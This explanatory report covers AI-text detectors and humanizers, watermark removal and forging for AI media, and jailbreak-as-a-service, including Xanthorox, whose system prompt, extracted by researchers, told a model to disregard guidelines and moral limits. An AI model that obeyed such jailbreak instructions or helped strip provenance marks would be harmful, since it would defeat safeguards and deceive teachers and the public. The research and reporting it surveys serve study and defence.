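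### Companies that sell to both sides

Grammarly helps professors look for AI writing, and it also helps students rewrite it. Constantin notes that GPTZero, which began as a Princeton thesis on detection, can now write a full paper with citations in seconds. QuillBot and Undetectable AI each offer both a detector and a humanizer.

A company that sells both AI detection and rewriting has a conflict of interest, because each false positive may create a customer for its rewriting tool. An honest student has no use for a humanizer until she fears that a detector will flag her work. Schools create the opposite incentive, because they will stop buying a detector that accuses too many innocent students. The strength of the conflict therefore depends on where a company's revenue comes from. There is no evidence that Grammarly or GPTZero has inflated a score.

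Companies that sell only detection also benefit from humanizers, which give them a new problem to solve. Turnitin (2025) announced its humanizer detection in a press release that called the easy availability of humanizers a growing threat to academic integrity. Alexios Mantzarlis, who studies online deception, told the Reuters Institute that detector companies depend on large institutions paying to use detection scores for important decisions, which he considers the worst use of those scores.

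Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". She wants educators to accept that people and AI will produce most future writing together. Teachers may come to agree with her, but her company sells AI writing tools and so has a commercial interest in that view.

### Invented scores

A seller without school customers has no commercial reason to make its AI detector accurate. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP tested three such services, JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely, for an investigation published in The Star as *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026). They submitted human writing in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English, including passages from a 1916 Hungarian classic, and the services wrongly gave all of it a high AI score. JustDone rated a human-written report on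 the US-Iran war "88% AI content", then offered to remove the traces of AI for up to $9.99.

The services flagged even nonsense as AI writing, and two of them seemed to work without an internet connection. AFP took this as a sign that the scores might be scripted. The offline result alone doesn't prove that, since a small detector could run inside a web browser, but it is much more suspicious combined with the verdict on nonsense. A program that labels everything as AI never misses AI text, so a student who tests it with a chatbot's essay will be impressed. She would have to test something she knew a person had written to discover the problem, and by then she might be worried enough to pay.

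TextGuard told AFP that its results "are considered accurate within our technology". JustDone said that no detector is fully accurate and that its free version uses a lighter model, which may be less precise. Debora Weber-Wulff, an academic in Germany who has studied detectors, called the services scams because they sell a humanizer that often replaces ordinary phrases with nonsense. Using it could therefore make an honestly written essay worse.

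Exploding Topics estimates that JustDone alone had about 1.1 million visits in November 2025. Two of the three services claimed to have users at top institutions such as Cornell University, which told AFP that it has no established relations with AI detector companies. Pro-government influencers in Hungary have also used the scores, sharing screenshots from JustDone to support an unfounded claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

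## How well humanizers beat AI-text detectors

Whether a humanizer works depends heavily on which detector is used and when. In tests published between August 2025 and November 2026, the share of humanized text that leading detectors missed ranged from almost none to almost all. One brand of humanizer did very well in one of these tests and badly in another within a few months of it.

### What detectors measure

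Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. Chatbots choose words that their language model rates as likely, so another language model can usually guess the next word more easily in a chatbot's text than in a person's. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two free detectors that researchers often use for comparison, refine this idea. Other detectors, such as the commercial detector Pangram, are classifiers, which learn to separate human from AI writing by training on labelled examples of each. Classifiers respond more to style and word choice.

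All of these detectors look at wording, which is what a humanizer changes. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared texts before and after six kinds of humanizing and found that the meaning stayed fairly stable while the grammar changed a good deal. A humanizer can therefore keep a chatbot's argument while removing most of what the detector measures.

Rewriting doesn't always help, though, because the program doing it is usually a language model that adds its own patterns to the text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes a test in which a small general-purpose model rewrote ChatGPT's answers in a more casual style. Light rewriting made them easier to detect because they then contained both models' patterns.

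In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested a well-known academic paraphraser against nine detectors. Paraphrasing made five of the nine better at ranking AI texts above human ones. But when the researchers set each detector to flag only 1% of untouched human writing, all nine caught fewer AI texts than before. Binoculars, for example, caught 68% instead of 74%. Both results are possible because paraphrasing made the AI texts score more alike, so fewer reached the extreme scores that a strict cut-off requires. Shill and Nandi conclude that ordinary paraphrasing no longer evades most detectors, but paraphrasing by a tool built for evasion still does.

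### One humanizer against two detectors

The humanizer Undetectable AI got nearly everything past two leading detectors in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, which researchers at the University of Notre Dame published in August 2026. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Just under half dated from 2013–15, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023–25. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three AI versions of each abstract: a polished version of the original, a version polished using the full article as well, and a new abstract written from the article alone. The researchers scored everything on Pangram and GPTZero, before and after humanizing.

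| Detector | Abstracts from | AI versions missed before humanizing | AI versions missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 2013–15 | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| Pangram | 2023–25 | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| GPTZero | 2013–15 | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| GPTZero | 2023–25 | 38.4% | 96.1% |

Most of the abstracts that the detectors missed before humanizing were polished ones. When Gemini had written the abstract from scratch, the case closest to a student handing in a chatbot's essay, Pangram missed under 3% and GPTZero about 15%. So the humanizer defeated detectors that had worked quite well.

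Detectors flagged 38–80% of the polished abstracts, which led the researchers to argue that honest AI editing now carries more risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. But the polished abstracts count as AI text in the miss rates and as honest work in the 38–80% figure, and the researchers warn against treating the misses and these flags as the same kind of error. A university that bans all AI assistance would consider an 80% flag rate on polished text a success.

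The labels are also approximate. The researchers treated every published abstract as human and everything Gemini had touched as AI, although some scientists may have used a chatbot to write the recent abstracts. Abstracts are shorter and more formal than most student essays. The study used one humanizer at one setting, and it didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense.

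The study's third detector was GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, which judged the same abstracts. It missed only 20–31% of the humanized ones, but it also flagged as AI-written 47% of the originals from 2013–15, which no chatbot could have written.

### The same brand on a leaderboard

The AI Humanizer Benchmark is a public leaderboard that tests 11 commercial humanizers each month. Each humanizer rewrites the same 33 AI-written texts, including essays, blog posts, business emails and news articles, and seven commercial detectors score how likely it is that a person wrote each rewrite. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports that the products' average "human" scores in October 2026 ranged from 0.13, for Undetectable AI, to 0.96.

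The difference between an average score and a pass rate can't explain the gap. With an average of 0.13, at most 26% of the individual scores can have reached 0.5, the cut-off in the Notre Dame study. (If 26% were exactly 0.5 and the rest were zero, the average would be 0.13.) In that study, at least 96% of the humanized text passed.

Several other differences might explain it. The Notre Dame team used version 11 of the humanizer with settings meant for doctoral-level articles, and the leaderboard may have used a different version or settings. The texts also differed, and a marketing email has fewer of the long academic words that the humanizer cut from the abstracts. The detector companies may also have retrained their products on this humanizer's output between the two tests. Nobody has rerun one test under the other's conditions, so how much each difference mattered is unknown.

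It is also unclear who runs the leaderboard, which is a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Wang and colleagues cite it by name without listing a person or company. This matters because a humanizer seller would gain a lot from running a ranking that its own product wins. A different leaderboard with almost the same name, AI Humanizer Benchmarks' *Best AI Humanizer* (2026), is also unsigned. It is billed as independent and repeatedly names one product the winner. In September 2026 it gave Undetectable AI a "detector bypass" score of 82% and ranked it second overall among seven products. The product it ranked last averaged 0.77 on the Hugging Face leaderboard a month later, far above Undetectable AI.

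Detector companies publish their own figures, and they have an interest in showing that humanizers fail. In August 2025, Pangram reported catching 90.3% of Undetectable AI's output, the lowest rate among the 20 humanizers it listed.

| Test | Detectors | Texts | Result for Undetectable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, August 2025 | Its own | Its own test set | 90.3% caught |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, August 2026 | Pangram and GPTZero | Academic abstracts | 4% or less caught |
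| AI Humanizer Benchmarks, September 2026 | Unnamed | Several kinds | 82% "bypass" score |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 leaderboard | Seven commercial | Essays, emails, articles and others | Average "human" score of 0.13 |

These figures would fit a contest in which the lead changes hands, but the tests differ in too many ways to establish that.

Detectors can also differ widely on the same humanized text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write matching ones. They then put every AI passage through another humanizer, StealthGPT. Before this step, none of the three commercial detectors missed more than 7% of any model's output in any genre. After it, Pangram missed no more than 5%, Originality.AI missed 2–21% and GPTZero missed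 26–77%. Pangram wrongly flagged 1% or less of the human passages in every genre.

Pangram detected nearly all of one humanizer's output in 2025 but missed nearly all of another's in 2026. A seller's claim to beat "AI detectors" therefore means little unless it names the detector and the date, and a detector company's claim to catch humanizers needs similar details.

### Detectors trained on humanized text

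The obvious defence is to buy humanized text and train the detector on it. *DAMAGE* (2025), by three researchers at Pangram, describes an early attempt. They audited 19 humanizers, retrained their detector on humanized text, and tested it against a model trained to beat it. Pangram's strong results later in 2025 suggest this worked for a time. But the company had been studying humanizers for well over a year when the Notre Dame paper appeared, and its detector still missed almost all of one humanizer's output.

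Bao and colleagues independently tested ImBD, a research detector trained on text that AI models had rewritten. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of human writing, ImBD caught 85% of ordinary AI text and 34% of humanized text. Fast-DetectGPT, which had no such training, caught 81% and 31%. The training made ImBD better overall at ranking humanized text above human text, but made little difference at the strict cut-off a school would want.

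Their own method recovers part of the loss without retraining. A language model first simplifies the text, which removes much of the style but keeps the content. It then rewrites the text on another topic in the same style. The detector scores the original and both altered versions, and a simple statistical model combines the three scores. This raised Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate on humanized text from 31% to 44%, but took about two seconds per text, ten times as long as before.

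About three-quarters of the humanized texts in that test came from general-purpose AI models. Three commercial humanizers produced 765 of the rest, and human editors produced 250. The commercial tools' texts were much harder for the basic detector to catch than the editors' texts, and they cost about 65 cents each, compared with $8 for the editors'. The editors followed fixed instructions, so a writer determined to beat a detector might do better.

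A humanizer may be less effective against a detector that its seller hasn't tested. Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between options, whether a human or an AI had written each text. The texts included 92 passages of US government prose and AI rewrites of them that had been run through a free humanizer. At a cut-off that flagged 5% of the human passages, Jev caught 57% of the humanized versions, while four established detectors caught 5–20%. One of the four, RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser in 2023, caught only 5%.

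The commercial detectors had rated one leaderboard product's output the most human, but Jev also gave that output an average AI probability of 0.86. This is consistent with sellers tuning their products to the detectors they know. But the leaderboard has no human texts for comparison, and Jev classified 24% of the human government passages as AI at its usual cut-off of 0.5.

### What the rewriting damages

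A humanizer that beats the detector may still make the essay worse. Wang and colleagues used a program to check whether the products preserved the numbers, names and quoted passages in the leaderboard's texts. Of the 33 texts, 20 contained at least one such detail, and each of the 11 products changed or dropped details in 35–65% of those 20.

The products altered quoted passages most often, and none kept more than four of the 15 word for word. But only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The rest included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, where a change of wording does no harm. The products altered numbers or names in 11–58% of the documents that contained them, and ten of the 11 products did so in more than a fifth. There were too few documents for differences between individual products to mean much.

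The program flagged some alterations that weren't real and missed some that were. An outside check by an AI system agreed with 26 of the 31 alterations the program had flagged. In one case the program missed, a humanizer changed advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" to "take it easy the day before". The program counted the number as preserved because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

It wasn't designed to look for invented details either, and humanizers add them. In one example from Jabarian and Imas, StealthGPT rewrote a short note on respectful language and attributed the advice to a 2017 recommendation by a "Council of Mayo Clinic", which the original hadn't mentioned. In another, StealthGPT added a state employee to a news story and gave her a job title.

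Humanizers that do more of this damage don't seem to evade detectors better. Wang and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how well a product preserved details and how human its output scored on detectors. Undetectable AI had the lowest "human" score on the leaderboard and still altered 55% of the documents. Pangram reports that humanizers with more fluent output are easier to detect, but fluent text can still contain wrong numbers.

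In the buyer's sum, this damage is part of q, the value lost to a poor result. It may also raise r, the chance of getting caught. A teacher can check quotations, and a student who can't explain why his essay misquotes the set text may be caught even if the essay passes the detector.

### Testing against the detector

A seller can test its product by running the output through the detectors its customers want to evade. Braswick, who runs content for a humanizer company, writes that every quarter her team runs raw output from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the major humanizers and checks the results on detectors including GPTZero and Turnitin. Her post is an advertisement, so its rankings are weak evidence, but there is no reason to doubt that the company runs such tests.

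Detector scans cost very little. At the fees Jabarian and Imas recorded in 2025, scoring 1,000 passages of mixed lengths cost about $23 on Pangram, $41 on Originality.AI and $57 on GPTZero. Restricting a detector to institutions makes testing harder, but Braswick's team still lists Turnitin, which has this restriction. Students can already buy individual reports from resellers.

The detector company gets worse feedback than the humanizer seller. The seller knows within seconds whether a rewrite has passed, while the company can't tell an essay that gets past its detector from one a human wrote. To find its misses, the company has to buy humanized text itself. Bao and colleagues paid 65 cents a text, and at that price 1,000 samples from each of 19 humanizers would cost around $12,000. That isn't much for a company selling to universities, but the company has to buy more whenever an important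 humanizer changes.

Checking that the retrained detector doesn't wrongly flag more human writing is probably harder than buying samples. The company needs recent text that it knows people wrote, which is now difficult to find. Jabarian and Imas used passages from before 2020 for this reason, and the Notre Dame team couldn't tell whether the flags on its recent originals were errors. A detector can have a very low false positive rate on old novels and news stories but a higher one on what students write today.

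A humanizer may cost almost nothing to start, but to keep it ahead of a particular detector, the seller must pay part of F, the cost of finding a workaround, after every serious update. Undetectable AI offers to refund the cost of humanizing a text if it doesn't pass as human, so it bears some of the cost of falling behind. The refund covers the customer's price, p, but not the penalty, L, which may be a failed course.

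Schools pay too, because they have to scan every essay to find the few written by AI. At the 2025 fees, scanning 1,000 essays of about 1,000 words each would cost roughly $50–130. If 100 of the students had each paid about a dollar to humanize theirs, they would have spent a similar amount, about $100 in total. Jabarian and Imas expect this arms race to continue. They want routine public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks, so that schools can adjust their cut-offs before a new humanizer has spread widely.

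### The cost to honest writers

For someone who uses AI only to polish her own work, a humanizer may be an effective way to avoid an accusation. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, humanizing cut Pangram's flag rate on recent AI-polished abstracts from 80% to under 4%. But if the detector's next update makes it better at catching humanized text, a teacher who rechecks the student's essay could get a very different score.

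The risk varies by subject. Among the untouched abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Some theologians may have used chatbots, so these flags aren't confirmed errors. Neither detector flagged any untouched abstract from 2013–15 in any field, which suggests either that academic prose has since become more like a chatbot's or that chatbots helped write some of the newer abstracts.

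Small changes to a file can also get an honest writer flagged. Shill and Nandi altered human texts the way earlier researchers had altered AI texts, because real documents pass through grammar checkers and formatting tools. Each detector was set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, but one flagged 98% after changes that a reader couldn't see. A more powerful version of Fast-DetectGPT detected AI text better in clean documents, but it wrongly flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts, compared with 2% for the weaker version. Cleaning the files before scoring them brought the false positive rate back to about 1%. The nine detectors were research tools, and commercial ones may already clean files first.

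Some detectors also wrongly flag more human writing when the text is short. When both were set to wrongly flag 1% of full-length human texts, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, while Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1%. But Fast-DetectGPT caught only 32% of AI texts at that length, down from 72%. In the Chicago study, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human passages under 50 words in any genre. A teacher who checks short exam answers could therefore wrongly accuse almost no students, or more than half of those who wrote their own answers, depending on the detector.

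## Watermark removers and what marks on AI media can withstand

An AI-text detector has to guess where a text came from. A mark should require less guessing, because the AI company adds it and knows what to look for. Companies use visible logos, provenance metadata and hidden watermarks. OpenAI and Anthropic both follow a metadata standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, covers text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University.

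### What ordinary handling does to a mark

People often destroy marks by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that metadata can disappear when someone uploads or downloads a file, and that resizing the file, changing its format or taking a screenshot can break the metadata. A screenshot loses the metadata because it copies only what is on the screen. Someone who forwards an AI picture to a family chat may strip its metadata without knowing it had any.

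A visible logo survives all of this unless someone crops it out. A hidden watermark often survives too, but OpenAI's help page says that compression, cropping, noise and format changes can degrade it. A short audio clip may contain too little of the watermark to detect.

| Mark | After a screenshot or re-upload | Who can read it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | Usually still there | Anyone who recognises it | Which generator made the file |
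| Provenance metadata | Often gone | Anyone with a free checker | Which tool made the file, when, and sometimes how someone edited it |
| Hidden watermark | Often still there, sometimes weaker | Anyone the company lets use a detector | That the company's tool was probably involved |

OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026 so that the images could still be identified if their metadata was lost. Its public checker looks for both the watermark and the metadata. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost them.

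### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised a visible watermark and C2PA metadata in every video, and described internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. About a week later, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* identified half a dozen websites that offered to remove the visible watermark. The reporters tested three, and each removed it seamlessly in seconds. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable, since removal tools had followed earlier generators within hours.

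Every video had the same logo, though it moved around the frame, so a program that could remove it from one video could probably remove it from the rest. This is another case of "break once, break everywhere", and F in the seller's calculation is very small.

Some customers may not have needed a remover, because OpenAI itself offered clean copies. BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public* reported that the first Sora's $200-a-month Pro plan included "download without watermark" at launch, while the $20 plan didn't. The evidence for Sora 2 comes mostly from users. OpenAI's safety document for the model, *Sora 2*, said that videos downloaded from the company's own site or app would carry a moving logo. On 11 October, Roboin Blog (2025) relayed reports that the logo had vanished without any announcement from videos that Pro subscribers made from text, including old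 ones. A user who tested downloads for the LessWrong post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* also found that only Pro subscribers could get a copy without the logo.

OpenAI also changed its wording. By March 2026, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) promised visible watermarks on "many outputs" instead of all of them. It guaranteed them on shared videos made from photographs of people, and didn't mention subscription plans. A more expensive plan therefore very probably did remove the logo, though OpenAI's statement doesn't say so. A scammer who hopes to take thousands of dollars from a victim can afford $200, so even if removal sites had never existed, a viewer would have learned little from a missing logo.

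The LessWrong test also contradicted OpenAI's promise about metadata, because the tester found C2PA metadata only in the videos without a logo. If this was generally true, a removal site that took the logo off an ordinary user's video left it with neither a logo nor metadata. One person's test of one download route can't establish how often this happened.

OpenAI's internal search tools were a better defence against removal sites, because a seller can't alter the copy on OpenAI's servers. But only OpenAI could run the search, and it may soon be unable to. In March 2026 the company announced that it would discontinue Sora to narrow its focus and save computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and developers' access ends on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In the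 same notice, OpenAI says it will permanently delete users' Sora data once they have had time to export it. The notice doesn't mention the search tools, but they need stored copies to compare suspicious clips with, and clips already shared elsewhere will stay online after the deletion.

### Removers and photo editors

A website that advertises the removal of one company's logo is plainly a watermark remover. A photo editor is harder to classify, because people use it to crop and retouch pictures for many reasons, and it may drop the metadata when they save a copy, whether or not they want that. If a remover is anything that removes marks, the term covers every photo editor and any social network that strips metadata from uploads, and such a network might well remove more marks than any other tool or service.

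It is more useful to define a remover as a service that its seller presents as a way to get rid of marks. This definition excludes photo editors, even when someone uses one to hide a logo. Laws against removal have to draw a similar line. The definition also does not depend on the customer's motives, which may be innocent. In *How to remove Sora 2 watermark from the video?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who denied doing "anything sketchy" wanted an unmarked copy of a video for a project and asked whether a more expensive plan would provide one.

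No reliable figures exist for the number of removal services, their customers or their income. 404 Media reported neither prices nor traffic, and the web rankings used to roughly gauge the humanizer trade cover only writing and editing sites. Free tools probably limit what anyone can charge. The LessWrong tester noted that many websites erase C2PA metadata for free, so the price p for a single file may well be zero. A paid service would have to offer something more, such as handling files in bulk or leaving fewer traces in the picture.

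### Why no hidden watermark is safe from everyone

A hidden watermark is harder to remove than a logo because the remover can't see it. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether better engineering could make one that nobody can remove. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the output significantly worse. They proved that no watermark can be strong if these premises hold:

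1. The attacker can judge quality. Given a request and a possible answer, he can tell whether the answer is good.
2. The attacker can make random changes that leave a good answer good reasonably often, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.
3. The detector has a low false positive rate, so it rarely flags work that doesn't carry the watermark.

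Any usable detector has to satisfy the third premise. The first two let the attacker move away from the original answer while keeping the quality high. After enough changes, he has in effect a random good answer with no particular connection to the company's secret key. The detector then flags it about as often as it flags unmarked work, so if the false positive rate is 1%, his chance of getting caught is also about 1%. He doesn't need to know the key or even which watermarking scheme the company uses.

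In practice, Zhang and colleagues removed the watermarks of three text schemes, and of others for models that handle images, with only minor loss of quality. Removal can still take a lot of work, because "limited computing power" in this kind of mathematics can mean a great many changes, each of which takes time and has to be checked. The proof also doesn't show that a casual evader will remove a watermark by accident, and it doesn't rule out a company tracing a file from its own records.

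The two assumptions about the attacker are the most questionable. Someone who wants a legal contract in a language he can't read can't judge whether an altered version is still sound. If an attacker is much worse than the watermarked model at judging text quality, a watermark can in theory survive any change that doesn't ruin the text. But he can use another AI model to judge for him, and Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. An attacker who has a good enough model of his own may not need the watermarked one.

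### How well image watermarks hold up

The proof allows for a watermark that is hard to remove, so it matters how much today's watermarks can withstand. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) tested three image schemes. Software could still decode the watermarks with around 88–93% accuracy after 10% of an image was cropped off. AI editing did far more damage. In the most targeted test, accuracy for a scheme called StegaStamp fell to effectively 0%. Less targeted AI editing also sharply reduced accuracy, while changing the picture so little that viewers should see no meaningful difference, according to the paper.

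StegaStamp was a hard target. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of many image watermarking schemes, ranks it as the most robust of those that add a watermark to a finished image. The benchmark uses a strict test, counting how many marked images a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only one unmarked image in 10,000. Two schemes that add the watermark while the AI model generates the image held up much better when another AI system rewrote the image. A company that runs its own generator therefore has a better option than one that marks finished images, although the impossibility proof applies to both.

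SynthID marks images after they are generated. *MarkNull* (2026) tested it on 20 pictures from Imagen 3, a Google image generator. The watermark withstood a simple attack but failed under stronger ones. *MarkNull* attributes the failures to the watermark being added after generation, which is consistent with *WARP*'s ranking. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise failure rate, and Google may have changed the system since. But OpenAI now uses SynthID too, so a remover that worked on Google's pictures might also work on OpenAI's.

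### Hidden watermarks in text

A text watermark has less room than an image watermark because a paragraph has far fewer words than a photograph has pixels. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a chatbot often has several equally good words to choose from, such as "overcast" and "grey" for a cold day, and normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key combined with the preceding few words determines the choice instead. Anyone with the key can check whether the words in a text fit the pattern it would produce.

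One match doesn't show that a text is marked, since unmarked text also matches some of the time. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) gives a made-up paragraph with eight words that could have been different. Seven of them match the key in the marked version and four in the ordinary version. If each word has an even chance of matching by luck, an unmarked paragraph would score seven or more about 3.5% of the time, which is too often to justify accusing anyone. In a text ten times as long, an unmarked version would reach the same share, at least 70 matches out of 80, about once in 600 billion texts.

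Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the company's detector found the watermark more often in longer passages. With a target false positive rate of 1%, it detected the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics, where a writer has fewer words to choose from.

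After a quarter of the words changed, detection fell to 17%. That may seem a large drop for a modest edit, but in a scheme like Claude's, each choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the check on the next few. Suppose that each choice depends on the previous four words. A check then works only if all five words are still in place. If a quarter of the words change at random, the share of checks that still work is

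0.75⁵ ≈ 24%.

So changing a quarter of the words would destroy about three-quarters of the evidence. OpenAI's scheme may differ in details, but any scheme that relies on neighbouring words has this problem to some degree.

Paraphrased text can still carry a detectable watermark if it is long enough. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that an earlier watermark could still be detected after people had heavily paraphrased the text, given an average of 800 tokens (about 600 words) and a false positive rate of one in 100,000. This was a research scheme, though, and people who paraphrase by hand tend to leave some of the original phrases intact. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found that paraphrasing and translation weakened SynthID's text watermark. The paper proposes a variant that also takes account of meaning,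 which raised F1, a score that penalises both missed watermarks and false alarms, by an average of 11.1% across four attacks.

Companies are still improving their watermarks. In December 2026, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that false positive rate, about one of the 900 honest essays in the earlier example would be wrongly flagged, compared with nine at OpenAI's 1%. The two companies tested their own products on different texts, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable.

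### What humanizer sellers claim to strip

Humanizer sellers advertise that rewriting strips hidden marks from chatbot text. Whether the text has such a mark depends on the chatbot and on where the customer lives. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every. Anthropic began watermarking text from its new Claude models in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide and has since added older models. In October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out a narrower plan. Rijo reports that OpenAI would add a watermark to ChatGPT's text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere the watermark would stay off by default, and developers could switch it on for certain models.

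An American student who pastes a ChatGPT essay into a humanizer is therefore probably paying to remove a watermark that isn't there. If she used Claude, the seller's claim is plausible. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. A humanizer's rewrite falls somewhere in between, and the student can't tell how much of the watermark is left.

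### Secret keys and restricted detectors

The seller usually can't find out whether the watermark is gone either. A humanizer company can test its output on commercial AI-text detectors, but not on the detectors for Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark. Without the key, it doesn't know which words carry the pattern, so it has to change more of them than necessary. This raises q in the buyer's sum, since heavier rewriting does more damage to an essay. The buyer also remains unsure about r, the chance of getting caught.

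Public checkers remove that advantage. *MarkNull* did not have access to Google's detection software, so it used Gemini, which will check a picture for SynthID, to test whether the watermark was still there. A seller could do the same, or use OpenAI's public checker for pictures and audio. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", so it may be more concerned about wrongful accusations than about removers.

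Restricting access to the detector slows removers down but can't stop them, because the impossibility proof applies even when the key is secret. Access can also leak. Students already buy reports from an AI-text detector whose maker deals only with institutions, and a school's access to a watermark detector would be worth reselling too.

Secrecy keeps most people from using the mark. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people can't test for Claude's watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who can apply to use the detector, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. A student whose university finds the watermark in her essay can't repeat the test at home, and the public has to take much of what the companies say about their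 error rates on trust. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that social media platforms should check uploads for AI content. Unless they do, a hidden watermark doesn't help people watching a viral clip, even if it survives.

Anthropic lets only a limited group use its text detector, but offers the public a free checker for the metadata in files, which is a less durable mark. Making the metadata checker public does little harm, because metadata is easy to strip whether or not people can check it.

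### Whom the makers expect to stop

None of the companies claims that its marks will stop someone determined to remove them. OpenAI says its marks help people judge whether content "is what it claims to be", and calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". *MarkNull* describes Google's image watermark as designed for large-scale provenance verification, which means sorting huge numbers of mostly unaltered files. Anthropic says people can get around its text watermark by editing "to some extent".

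Tobac takes much the same view of C2PA metadata, which she says will still work on "less persistent AI slop generators" but won't stop dedicated bad actors. She and Farid both think companies should keep using watermarks anyway. Farid adds that somebody will eventually release a comparable generator without the safeguards, and its users won't need a remover.

A mark that a determined forger can remove can still be worthwhile, because a lot of AI content comes from people who don't care whether anyone recognises it. A platform that wants to label most AI pictures needs marks that survive casual uploading more than it needs marks that no forger can remove. Metadata also does poorly with casual users, who lose it without trying, while hidden watermarks do better.

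### Forged marks

People can also add AI marks to media that no AI made. Anyone who can edit video can paste a generator's logo onto genuine footage, which would give a politician caught on camera an excuse to call it fake. Signed metadata is harder to forge because the forger needs the company's private signing key. Hidden watermarks may be less secure. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers transferred watermarks made with open-source tools from one image to another. A study for the European Commission (2026) treats how hard a text watermark is to learn and forge as part of the watermark's reliability. Nobody knows how often people forge marks outside the laboratory.

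*Authenticated Contradictions* is mainly about files whose metadata and hidden watermark disagree. For example, a picture's signed metadata might credit a human photographer while its pixels carry an AI company's watermark. Software that checks only one would find nothing wrong, so a checker needs to read both and report any conflict.

A genuine mark can also mislead people. Claude marks whatever it processes, including human work it was asked to translate or convert to another format. A lightly proofread text may contain too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. If a witness writes a statement in Ukrainian and her lawyer has Claude translate it into English, the detector will give much the same result for the translation as for a statement Claude made up.

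## Jailbreaks sold as a service

Businesses also sell ways around a hosted chatbot's refusals and filters, even though the company that runs the chatbot can update those safeguards at any time. In jailbreak-as-a-service, the seller runs a website or app that adds a jailbreak to each customer's request, sends the request to a mainstream model and returns the answer. The customer doesn't need to write or see the jailbreak.

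Criminal forums use much the same language to advertise several other products. A jailbreak prompt is only text, which the buyer has to use with their own account. A stolen account gives the buyer the genuine model with its refusals intact. A home-made criminal model would be trained by criminals and run on their own machines, so no AI company could see what customers asked or cut them off. Such a model would be worth a higher price, and sellers often claim to have one.

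### Xanthorox

A subscription to Xanthorox, a chatbot first announced on the messaging app Telegram in October 2024, cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. A $2,500 annual package added custom training and round-the-clock support. Its developer claimed that Xanthorox used custom-built models, ran on its own servers and didn't depend on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the product for the security company Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. When they asked the chatbot for its standing instructions, it printed them. Much of the text told the model to disregard guidelines and moral limits. The model's extra training seemed to have the same purpose, apart from giving it a flirtatious personality. This suggests that the developer started with a model that had safeguards, since an unrestricted model would have little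 need for jailbreaking.

The chatbot also said repeatedly that it was based on Gemini, which Google runs only on its own infrastructure. This was weak evidence by itself, because chatbots are often wrong about what they are. But Google then investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini.

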